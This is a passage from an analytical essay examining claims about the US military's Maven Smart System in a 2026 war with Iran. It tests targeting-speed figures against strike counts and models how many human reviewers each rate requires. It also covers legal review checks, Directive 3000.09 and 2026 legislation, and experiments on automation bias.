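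Accuracy figures are even scarcer. In 2024 Bloomberg published results from US military tests in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The 60 percent figure could mean two things. If it is the share of Maven's labels that were right, an analyst reviewing 1,000 labels would have to catch about 400 wrong ones. If it is the share of real objects that Maven found, Maven missed about 400 of every 1,000, and an analyst who checked only its labels would not see them.

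These results are more than two years old and computer vision has since improved, so they are not a guide to the software used over Iran. No newer figures appear to be public, and Tech Brew was still quoting the 2024 numbers during the war. CSIS writes that performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts" but gives no percentages, and an unnamed officer told The Economist that the software tends to be better than a harried analyst at recognising civilian objects. The military very likely has better data. Cogbill said in 2024 that testers re-examined the algorithms every 90 days and compared them with earlier baselines, which should have produced a long series of scores by now.

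### The best case for a large saving

The best argument that 20 people could replace a far larger staff is that the larger staff spent most of its time gathering data. Cukor put the split at 97 percent gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If that split held for all 2,000 people, their analysis added up to the full-time work of 60 people (2,000 × 0.03), and software that gathered the data would make the other 1,940 unnecessary.

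The targeting officer's estimate brings the number of people even closer to 20. If each of the 60 people handled 80 targets an hour instead of 30, the job would need 60 × 30/80, or about 23 people. This result depends heavily on Cukor's percentage.

| Share of time spent gathering data | Analysis done by 2,000 staff, as full-time people | People needed at 80 targets an hour instead of 30 |
|---|---|---|
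| 97 percent | 60 | 23 |
| 95 percent | 100 | 38 |
| 90 percent | 200 | 75 |

Cukor said "like 3 percent" in an interview, and he could hardly have told 3 percent from 10 without timing people. If the figure were 10 percent, removing the data-gathering would leave 200 of the 2,000 people, the same tenfold reduction that O'Callaghan reported from the classified study.

The calculation also assumes that the 2,000 were analysts. If they were the staff of the air operations centre, many were scheduling tankers or managing airspace, and Cukor's remark doesn't cover them. His frustration with military data came in large part from Afghanistan. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor relied on paper records there and hauled a computer to Kandahar that proved useful only as a heater. The 2003 cell had much better tools. An officer there showed Orban that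 he could call up satellite photographs, maps, available aircraft and weapon stocks for a target from one workstation. Although this was a demonstration for an Air Force reporter, the cell probably spent well under 97 percent of its time collecting data, and so had less to gain.

Some of the gathering would also shift to engineers, who have to connect the data feeds and repair them when they fail. People also check some of the data while they gather it. An analyst who phones another office for an image may learn that it is six months old, or that the person who labelled it had doubts. That call would fall under the 97 percent that Cukor describes as gathering data, and a cell of 20 that gets the image automatically would need another way to learn about such problems.

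## What the strike counts from Iran show

US forces struck an average of about 14 targets an hour in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, and about 42 an hour on the first day. At 1,000 an hour, they would have struck all the targets from those 38 days in about 13 hours. This gap doesn't show that the 1,000-per-hour figure is wrong, because that figure refers to decisions or recommendations rather than strikes, and much of what limits strikes has nothing to do with software.

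### The official counts

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the American campaign, published running totals of targets struck, but the earliest figures differ slightly. The Jerusalem Post reported 900 after 24 hours, 1,200 after 48 and 1,700 after 72, while WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* puts the 48-hour total slightly higher. By 5 March, Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) put the total for the first 24 hours at 1,000, and most later accounts say "over 1,000". Perhaps CENTCOM added late reports from the first day. The difference has little effect on the hourly rate, since 900 targets in a day is 38 an hour and 1,000 is 42.

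The US military then announced more than 2,000 targets in four days, according to *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a total of approximately 6,000 targets in its 12 March edition, more than 11,000 in its 28 March edition, and more than 13,000 in its 6 April edition.

| Period from the start of the war | Targets struck | Average per hour over the period | Average per day since the previous row |
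|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1,000 | 42 | 1,000 |
| 4 days | 2,000 | 21 | 333 |
| 13 days | 6,000 | 19 | 444 |
| 29 days | 11,000 | 16 | 313 |
| 38 days | 13,000 | 14 | 222 |

The last column better shows the pace at any given time, because the first day's high count raises every average that includes it. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* estimated that after the tenth day the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, or roughly 13 to 21 an hour. Based on CENTCOM's totals, the pace was near the bottom of that range in the second half of March and below it in the final nine days, though rounding makes the last figure uncertain by about 100 a day either way.

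Some reports call these 13,000 "strikes", but Airwars warns that there is no standard ratio between strikes and targets. CENTCOM's 28 March sheet gives the same round number, 11,000, for targets and for combat flights, but that doesn't mean each flight hit one target. A bomber can attack several targets in one flight, and ground-based rocket launchers hit targets without any flight.

### Why the counts don't settle the hourly claim

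A sustained 1,000 recommendations an hour would be 24,000 a day, about 70 times the 38-day average. For both numbers to be true without a backlog building up, staff would have had to dismiss about 69 of every 70 candidates, and nobody has reported anything like that. But a one-hour peak of 1,000 would be compatible with any of the totals in the table.

CSIS attributes the pace mostly to aircraft and munitions. On the first day, US forces fired long-range missiles that cost about $3.5 million each, and CENTCOM probably then slowed down to save them. The pace rose between the seventh and tenth days, when weaker Iranian air defences let aircraft fly closer and drop guided bombs costing under $100,000. After that, aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. If MSS had doubled its recommendations on the eleventh day, the number of targets struck might hardly have changed.

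CSIS says that forces worked from CENTCOM's "long-standing" target list on the first day, so staff had presumably found most of the 1,000 targets before the war. The first day's count therefore doesn't show that the software can find targets at that rate.

### When staff built the target lists

Nobody appears to have published when CENTCOM added targets to its list, so it's unclear how much of the list, if any, came from Maven. According to Defense One (2026), Maven compares public information with classified military databases to identify potential targets before and during a conflict. The Washington Post's sources, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, said that Maven and Claude "suggested hundreds of targets", supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. "Hundreds" could mean 200 or 900, and it isn't clear whether the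 system found these targets itself or picked them from existing files.

At least one entry on the list was reportedly out of date, which led to the strike on a school in Minab on the first day.

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 8 April that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran* (2026) gives the same figure from the same briefing. The other 9,000 or so were presumably deliberate. Many of these could not have moved. Caine's figures include 450 missile storage sites and 800 drone storage sites, and the White House breakdown that Klare cites lists another 1,450 industrial targets.

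Four thousand dynamic targets in 38 days is about 105 a day, or 4.4 an hour. This is the closest thing to a wartime test of fast targeting, because staff had to find or confirm these targets during the fighting. The rate was nearly four times the 28 missions a day that US forces flew against such targets in Iraq in 2003. The comparison is rough, since the Air Force counted missions and Caine counted targets, and the definition of "dynamic" may have differed between the two wars. Still, a fourfold rise is far smaller than the hundredfold saving in staff that people claim for the same software.

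CENTCOM's planning gives a rough idea of how many targets there were. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) reports that in July CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, suggested that a return to major combat could finish the 20 percent of designated targets that US forces had not struck in the spring. If the 13,000 were the other 80 percent, planners had designated about 16,000 targets. If the 4,000 dynamic targets were never on the list, the total was nearer 11,000. Software that produced 1,000 new and valid targets an hour would have filled either list within 17 hours. After that, it could only repeat targets or add ones that planners had not thought worth bombing.

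### The Israeli campaign

Israel struck Iran at the same time with its own aircraft and AI targeting systems, so its totals are not evidence about Maven, though they are easily mixed in with the American figures. CSIS counts more than 750 Israeli targets in the first 24 hours, in addition to the American 1,000, but the Israeli military announced 500 for the day, according to Airwars. Israel also counted strikes, reporting more than 7,600 by 13 March, according to FDD's Long War Journal (2026).

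Pentagon officials said the two countries together had struck over 15,000 targets by the fourteenth day. The American total was then a little over 6,000. Treating the 15,000 as a US figure would more than double the apparent American pace and attribute the output of another country's systems to Maven.

### The claims of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 targets a day

According to Katrina Manson's reporting, MSS could "process", in GZERO Media's wording, 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. CSIS cites her book for a tenfold gain from computer vision. Dividing 1,000 by that gain gives about 100 targets a day before Maven.

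The unnamed NGA official who credited language models with a further fivefold gain may also be the source of the 5,000 figure, since five times 1,000 is 5,000. If so, the two claims are one piece of evidence. It is also unclear what the figure measures. It might be what the software could rank in a day, or what a staff of unstated size could process.

"Process" can't mean "strike", because US forces never struck more than about 1,000 targets in one day, and at 5,000 a day they would have struck all of the campaign's 13,000 targets in less than three days. The rate for dynamic targets, 105 a day, is about the same as the sequence's figure for the time before Maven. The software may still have added something, since staff consider many more targets than they strike, but the strike counts don't support the higher numbers.

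CSIS seems to have mixed up the two meanings. It calls the first day's 1,000 targets "a tenfold increase over what was possible" before MSS. Bloomberg reported that Cooper, who had every reason to make the attack sound impressive, told the public it was nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Airwars thinks he meant firepower, not the number of targets. Even so, if the US launched an attack about half as large in 2003 without MSS, it's hard to believe that it couldn't have struck more than 100 targets in a day. A tenfold gain is more plausible for a narrower task, such as developing new targets during a war.

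### What Stanley's testimony timed

The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, made the strongest official claim for the software in his written testimony to Congress in May 2026. He wrote that MSS and its companion, the War Data Platform, "enabled U.S. forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets". "Enabled" could mean that MSS proposed each target, or only that staff used it at some point in the process. In the same passage, he also credited the data platform with sharing logistics and personnel records. He did not say how many targets MSS recommended.

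He said targeting timelines had gone "from days into seconds" and synchronising targeting had gone "from weeks to hours". Synchronising presumably means settling which units will strike which targets, when and with what. If that still takes hours, the whole process from finding a target to striking it can't take seconds, at least for strikes that need coordinating.

Other officials' remarks suggest that it was the sifting of data that sped up to seconds. Cooper said that AI tools sift through large amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can decide faster. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounts that his spokesperson told her the tools help to generate "points of interest". A point of interest is probably some way short of a target. Manson says that US staff passing locations to Ukraine in 2022 used the similar term "points of information"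 for anything just short of the legal definition of a target.

In another example, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Warning pilots that quickly could easily save an aircraft, but it doesn't involve choosing a target.

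Speeding up one step enormously can also make little difference to the total time. Suppose, as an invented example, that sifting the data used to take two days and synchronising took two weeks, and that they now take 20 seconds and six hours. Sifting would be more than 8,000 times faster, but the two steps together would be only 64 times faster, and synchronising would take up nearly all the remaining time. The same arithmetic applies to any process where one step is still slow. The software can't shorten the human review step to seconds without changing what the reviewer does.

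### Users and tokens

The Pentagon has also released usage figures for the software. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that MSS usage during the campaign rose by 38 percent on unclassified networks and 89 percent on classified ones, measured month to month. Peak daily token use rose by 4,425 percent, to about 20 billion.

A rise of 4,425 percent is a 45-fold increase. Over the same campaign, classified usage less than doubled and the daily number of targets struck mostly fell, so token use doesn't track the number of targets. Dividing 20 billion tokens by the average of 342 targets a day gives about 58 million tokens per target, or tens of millions of words, which is more than any officer read about a single target.

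Most of those tokens must have gone to other work. The Pentagon's spokesperson told Breaking Defense that MSS can summarise intelligence reports and draft possible courses of action, and that staff can use it to build their own applications and AI agents for routine tasks. Agents can use a lot of tokens because they may reread the same material at each step. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what users did with these features in Iran.

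User counts have a similar weakness, because they treat someone who logs in to look up a fuel stock the same as an officer who approves strikes. Stanley's 50,000 users ranged from field operators to senior commanders, and he mentioned hundreds working with shared material at the same time. He didn't say how many users were reviewing targets, which would be far more useful to know.

### Whether Maven made the pace possible

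Many commentators think AI sped up targeting in the war. Three days after the war began, an academic told Fortune (2026) that the speed and volume of the strikes were "AI-enabled" and would have been almost impossible without AI. In November, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the Washington Institute, a think tank, wrote that AI had generated recommendations at "unprecedented speed and scale" during the war.

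Past air campaigns give this view some support. Airwars found that before October 2023 air forces rarely claimed more than 250 targets in a day, and that the US-led coalition against Islamic State took six months to hit just over 3,000. It also cites reporting by the Israeli magazine +972 that the Israeli air force used to run out of worthwhile targets when it struck 100 to 200 a day, until an AI system called Habsora ("the Gospel") began supplying more. If US planners faced the same problem, the best evidence of Maven's contribution is that forces kept striking more than 300 targets a day in the weeks after the opening day, although the original list was running down.

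The opening day is weaker evidence. Manson told Hendrix that the first 1,000 targets don't "have to be because of AI". Pigman writes only that one can assume Maven played a central role. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. But it links that number to a Reuters report from 20 March, when CENTCOM's count was between 6,000 and 11,000, so that report can't be the source of the total. The claim about Maven's share also needs better support.

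In 2025, American forces struck just over 1,000 Houthi targets in Yemen in 52 days, or a little under 20 a day by Airwars' calculation. CENTCOM already had MSS by then, but the pace in Iran was about 17 times as high. MSS had improved in the meantime, but the more obvious explanation is that Iran is a much bigger country with far more to bomb, and that the US set out to do far more damage. So having the software doesn't by itself produce a fast campaign. It may still be necessary for one, but the strike counts can't be used to tell whether it is, because nobody fought the same war without it.

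### The July strikes and the argument about success

The 13,000 figure covers strikes only through early April, and US forces resumed bombing Iran in July. Israel National News' *CENTCOM* (2026) reported 90 targets in one wave on 9 July, and a second brief from the same outlet reported about 140 three days later. Singh (2026), in *US military says it completed 13th consecutive night of strikes on Iran*, reported that the US had struck on 13 consecutive nights by 23 July and that the attack that night lasted a little over two hours. If the wave of 140 took about as long, US forces were striking close to 70 targets an hour. That is faster than the average for the first day of the war, though the July operation was much smaller. CENTCOM doesn't appear to have published a total that includes July, and press accounts in late November were still using 13,000.

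President Trump paused the strikes on 24 July. Axios reported that Cooper had advised stopping because few designated targets were left and further bombing around the Strait of Hormuz was pointless unless the US returned to major combat. Cooper also said the two weeks of strikes had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, but Iran was still attacking tankers four months later.

Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor in November that leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the war did not bear this out. At an event held by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, he also named "scale" as what was unique about the war, and about the targeting done with MSS in particular (CFR's transcript). Targeting systems help forces strike more targets, but they don't assess whether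 doing so will win the war.

Cooper would presumably answer that the campaign did what it was meant to. The Washington Institute quotes him as saying that US forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power. Both men could be right if bombing could achieve those objectives but achieving them wasn't enough to win the war. The July strikes strengthen Feldstein's case, because two more weeks of bombing shouldn't have been necessary if Iran had lost its ability to threaten its neighbours.

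It's less clear how much of this is due to AI. O'Connor compares Cooper's remark about running short of targets with similar ones by General Curtis LeMay in the Korean War and Donald Rumsfeld in Afghanistan, neither of whom had anything like Maven. Air forces were evidently running out of targets without having won their wars long before software could speed up the process. Feldstein's argument would be more convincing if it gave an example of a bad decision leaders made in 2026 because the target counts looked so good.

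## What reviewing a target involves and how long it takes

The law of war and US military doctrine require staff to make a series of checks before a strike, but neither sets a minimum time for them. At 1,000 targets an hour, a ten-minute review of each would occupy about 167 people at once. At the rate US forces struck targets in Iran, the same review would occupy about seven people at once on the first day and an average of two or three over the 38 days. The strike counts are therefore no evidence that reviewers had to rush, but they also don't show how long the reviews took.

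### The required checks

An analyst first has to identify the missile launcher beside the warehouse, which means confirming that it is a launcher, that it belongs to the enemy and that it is at the given coordinates. Staff then have to establish that it is a military objective. Under the law of war, an object qualifies only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A working launcher easily meets this test. The warehouse meets it only if the enemy uses it, or intends to use it, for military purposes. That can change, so an assessment from last year may be out of date.

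Staff also compare the site and its surroundings with the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Then they estimate collateral damage, the harm that a particular weapon would probably do to civilians and civilian property nearby. The US method has five levels. A launcher alone in the desert may need only the first, while one beside an apartment block may need the fifth, which is an estimate of casualties. Reviewing two launchers of the same type can therefore take very different amounts of time.

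The commander has to judge proportionality, which means deciding whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. No formula exists for this, so software can help less with it than with the other checks. Planners must also take feasible precautions, such as choosing a smaller bomb or waiting until the warehouse workers have gone home.

| Check | What staff have to settle | Who normally does it |
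|---|---|---|
| Identification | What the object is, whose it is and where it is | Intelligence analysts |
| Military objective | Whether the law allows an attack on it now | Analysts and targeting staff, with a lawyer's advice |
| No-strike list | Whether it, or anything close by, has protection | Intelligence and targeting staff |
| Collateral damage estimate | How much harm a given weapon would do to civilians | Trained targeting staff and weapons specialists |
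| Proportionality | Whether that harm would be excessive | The commander, with a lawyer's advice |
| Precautions | Whether another weapon, time or angle would reduce the harm | Planners, weapons specialists and aircrew |
| Legal advice | Whether the strike complies with the law and the rules of engagement | A military lawyer |
| Approval | Whether to strike | The commander, or an officer with delegated authority |

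Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) lists the steps a headquarters follows, in order, based on an account by The Economist's Shashank Joshi. After the commander asks for options, an intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with the no-strike lists. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer explains the likely consequences to the commander. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff use it to write orders for individual units. Much of the checking happens before anyone schedules a strike.

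Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, described a 230-page manual on developing targets and its warning that failures of "due diligence" could damage US strategy. US doctrine separates vetting, in which intelligence staff check the evidence about a target, from validation, in which staff check that striking it would be lawful and would still serve the commander's aims.

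### Published times

Nobody appears to have published how long any of these checks took in Iran, or how long the Pentagon thinks they should take. The few figures available are for narrower tasks.

The targeting officer who told Manson he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven was allowing an average of 45 seconds for each. It isn't clear what he did in that time. He may have needed only to read a summary if a lawyer and an analyst had already finished their work, but otherwise 45 seconds is hardly enough to look at a photograph and check a list.

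An Israeli officer gave a shorter time for Lavender, an AI system that proposed people in Gaza as targets. According to Vision of Humanity, he told the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call that he spent 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the target was male. This was a different army with different software, but his account shows that a person can approve every target while making only one of the checks in the table.

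Any staffing calculation therefore has to assume a review time. Ten minutes is a round number with no official standing. It is probably longer than necessary for a launcher in open desert and too short for a building in a city, where the collateral damage estimate alone could take more than ten minutes.

### Whether Directive 3000.09 covers Maven

People arguing about human control of military AI usually cite the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military must test the systems under realistic conditions and give trained operators controls they can readily understand. People who authorise or operate the weapons must act with appropriate care and obey the law of war.

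None of this guarantees that a person looks at each target. The Congressional Research Service (2026) states that the requirement for human judgment doesn't mean such systems operate with a human in the loop. A commander could exercise judgment by choosing where and when to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. The same agency's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to some news reports, US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

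The directive probably doesn't cover MSS, because it exempts autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and MSS recommends targets and passes on orders but doesn't fire anything. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat software that fuses data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, and that doing so would require a new definition.

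However, one could argue that Directive 3000.09 applies to MSS. Probasco listed it first among the policies guiding the Pentagon's use of AI, in a note to her account of how MSS fits those policies. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system also includes weapons that suggest and rank targets for an operator to select, and MSS, the aircraft and the bomb could together count as such a system.

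Even if that argument succeeded, the directive would not require anyone to spend a minimum time reviewing a target. It would add requirements for testing MSS and designing its screens. Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the directive exempts semi-autonomous ones from that review.

### Changes to the rules in 2026

Congress's most recent law on Directive 3000.09, Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive to the congressional defence committees. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, each report must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate its duration. Lawfare adds that the section gives Congress a view of the Pentagon's legal analysis. But if the directive doesn't apply to MSS, the Pentagon needs no waiver to use the system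 and has nothing to report under the section.

The House bill for fiscal 2027 would address this gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the bill would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The bill names target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendations, which fairly describes what MSS does.

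The Senate committee's version is more detailed about control. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) explains that it would require operators to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't specify what human judgment would look like. The record-keeping may be more useful than the general language about judgment, because if the records included the time of each step, an investigator could see how long a reviewer had a target open.

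Congress had not finished the act by late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged members to include such limits. On 5 June, President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, or by early September. It's unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline.

The office that would test these systems may shrink at the same time. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the proposed budget of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, by two-thirds. Directive 3000.09 already makes this office responsible for judging whether the weapons it oversees have been rigorously tested, and the Senate bill would write a similar duty into law. The Pentagon had also moved in March 2025 to close its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps commanders reduce civilian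 harm. Neither office approves individual strikes, but the testing office could measure how often MSS and its users get targets wrong, and the civilian-protection staff could show commanders where the checks were failing.

The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), citing internal documents that Bloomberg saw, reports that the new version, which the Pentagon hasn't released, opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* goes further, describing a commander who watches AI-initiated strikes and may have only seconds to veto one, but it is a software vendor's blog post and therefore weak evidence. The April doctrine also came too late to govern most of the 38-day campaign.

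If the blog is right, it would matter a great deal whether reviewers must approve each strike or can only veto it. A shortage of reviewers delays strikes that need approval, but under a veto system, forces strike the targets that nobody had time to review.

### What officials have promised

Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, gave the main assurance about Iran in a video briefing on 11 March. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", he said, and also on when. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to ABC 17 News: "We follow the law and humans make decisions." In June, commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* distinguished AI that supports the process from AI that controls it.

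There is no good reason to doubt that a person approved each strike. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) disputes that people approve strikes in seconds. It describes analysts verifying intelligence and lawyers reviewing targets before a commander decides, and cites an Army manual that gives commanders final approval. But a manual shows what staff should do, and the article would be more persuasive if it reported how long these steps took during the war.

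The assurances would be equally true whether a commander spent an hour on a target or two seconds. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Cooper could answer them by publishing the median time reviewers spent on a target and the share of targets they rejected, neither of which would obviously help Iran.

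### How many reviewers a given rate needs

One person deciding on 1,000 targets an hour, one after another, would have 3.6 seconds for each. Twenty people who did nothing but review would handle 50 an hour each, or one every 72 seconds. The general rule is:

reviewers needed = targets per hour × hours per review

At ten minutes per target, one reviewer can check six targets an hour, so 1,000 targets an hour would need about 167 reviewers. The table shows the same calculation for other review times and for the two strike rates from Iran.

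| Time per review | At 1,000 an hour | At 42 an hour (first-day strikes) | At 14 an hour (38-day average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 12.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 minutes | 33 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 7 | 2.4 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 42 | 14 |

These are the numbers of people working at any one moment, so a headquarters running two 12-hour shifts needs twice as many. With about 28 reviewers across both shifts, CENTCOM could have had one person review each target struck in the 38 days for a full hour, which is not a large demand on a headquarters running a war.

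The two strike columns leave out the candidates that staff rejected, which also took time to review. If staff had rejected nine candidates for every target they struck on the first day, they would have reviewed about 417 an hour, and ten-minute reviews would have needed about 70 people. The Pentagon hasn't published the rejection rate, which matters as much as the strike rate.

The rule also gives only the minimum number of reviewers, because targets don't arrive evenly. Seven people taking ten minutes per target can review 42 an hour, which is almost exactly the first day's average, so they would hardly ever catch up after a busy spell. In the standard mathematical model of a queue, where targets arrive at random and review times vary, the average wait with seven reviewers eventually reaches about three hours. With nine reviewers, it is under two minutes. If the target is a launcher that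 will drive off within the hour, a team only two people short would be under strong pressure to hurry.

### What the simple calculation leaves out

Dividing an hour by the number of targets reviewed in it gives the average time between finished reviews. This equals the length of a review only if one person does them all in sequence. A headquarters with 1,000 reviewers working at the same time could spend an hour on each target and still approve one every 3.6 seconds on average.

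Most targets also need more than one reviewer. Suppose an analyst, a collateral damage specialist, a lawyer and a commander each spend ten minutes on every target. The work per target rises to 40 minutes, so reviewing 1,000 targets an hour would take 667 people. Reviewing targets at the first-day strike rate would take 28 people, and at the 38-day average rate it would take 9 or 10.

The commander is the scarcest of these people. If one officer working around the clock had to approve every strike, the first day's rate would leave 86 seconds for each, and the 38-day average would leave about four minutes. The final decision would be brief even if staff had spent hours on every target. Commanders can delegate approval, which gives each approver more time but often means that someone more junior judges proportionality.

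Quick dismissals greatly reduce the average review time. Many candidates are obviously wrong, such as a bus that a model has labelled as a launcher, and an analyst can reject them at a glance. If staff dismissed 90 percent of candidates in 15 seconds each and spent ten minutes on each of the others, the average would be 73.5 seconds, and 1,000 decisions an hour would need only 20 or 21 people. A cell of 20 could therefore come close to the Army's goal and still give ten minutes to every target it accepted.

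That result depends on most of the candidates being easy to reject. If only half could be dismissed quickly, the work would require about 85 people. Better software would also increase the average review time per candidate, because it would filter out the obvious mistakes and leave reviewers with the hard cases.

For deliberate targets, such as those on the long-standing list that CSIS describes, analysts can do much of the work long before the war. Studying 1,000 targets for ten hours each would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for five analysts.

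The first day's strike rate matters only for the final check before a strike. Rechecking 1,000 files for ten minutes each would take 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for 20 people. A shortage of staff would therefore not justify skipping the final check on a prepared list, provided that recent images of each site were available. Getting those images could well be harder than staffing the check.

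Staff can also approve similar targets together. If 40 launchers stand in one fenced military yard, a single decision may reasonably cover all of them, and 1,000 launchers grouped this way would need only 25 decisions. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows this, since an operator may select individual targets or a specific group. Grouping works well when the targets are lawful for the same reason and have similar surroundings, but badly for 40 city buildings that share only a label, because one of them may be next to a school.

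### The 3.6-second claim

Vision of Humanity converts the goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour into "one every 3.6 seconds". That is the pace of a whole force, and it would be the time one person has for each target only if that person made all the decisions. The same article says Cooper "seemingly" confirmed that the military had reached the benchmark when he said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. But he gave no number of decisions, and the processes he described mainly involved sifting data.

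The claim is weaker still when it is based on the software's output, as in Sandboxx's version, where MSS can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour. The number of nominations doesn't determine how long people spend reviewing each one. Staff might review the top 50 candidates for ten minutes each and leave the other 950 unreviewed. They would then miss possible targets, which is a military problem, but they wouldn't be approving any in 3.6 seconds.

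The Army's original goal is harder to defend in this way. Probasco described it as people making 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a candidate, so they could not meet it while leaving 950 candidates unread. Each decision takes some of a person's time, and the only ways to allow more time for each are to add people or to make decisions in groups.

The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour is therefore hard to reconcile with the 20-person staffing claim that often appears beside it. At ten minutes per decision, an army would need 167 reviewers. With 20 people, each decision would get 72 seconds on average, or less if they also had to rank targets and assign weapons. Probasco did not combine the two figures, but anyone who does is describing a cell that must either reject most candidates almost immediately or barely review any of them.

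## What experiments show about people checking machine recommendations

Reviewers can have ample time and still approve a bad target. In some experiments, people often followed a machine's wrong advice, while in others they gave its advice little attention, whether it was right or wrong. Nobody appears to have published how often reviewers using MSS catch its mistakes, so there is no good evidence yet for or against the claim that the software speeds up targeting without making it less accurate.

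### How missed errors add up

In an invented example, sensors pick up 1,000 objects, of which 100 are valid targets. A vision model flags 90 of the valid targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 900 objects, which is 45. A third of the 135 candidates on the reviewers' screens are therefore wrong, despite the 5 percent error rate. If the reviewers keep all the valid candidates and catch four in five of the errors, they still let 9 errors through.

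| Share of errors the reviewers catch | Valid targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Wrong share of all approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four in five | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| Three in five | 90 | 18 | 17% |
| Two in five | 90 | 27 | 23% |
| One in five | 90 | 36 | 29% |
| None | 90 | 45 | 33% |

The number of approved targets rises from 99 to 135 as the checking gets worse, so a headquarters that measured only throughput would mistake worse checking for better performance.

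The result also depends on how many of the objects are valid targets. If only 10 of the 1,000 were valid, the same model would flag 9 of them and about 50 others. Reviewers who caught four in five errors would then approve about 10 wrong targets and 9 right ones. An air force that has already hit the obvious targets could end up in this position even if its software and staff were as good as on the first day.

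Reviewers never see the 10 valid targets that the model missed in the first case, so they can't do anything about them. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI-enabled work can narrow the options long before a commander is aware that anyone has made a choice. Most experiments test what people do with advice once they have it, so they don't measure this narrowing.

### The aircraft experiments

Researchers distinguish two ways people misuse advice from machines. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

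Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a plane whose features the researchers had partly or fully hidden. They gave an initial answer. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

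People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. Among those who got AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and telling people the AI had been tested extensively raised it by less than two points.

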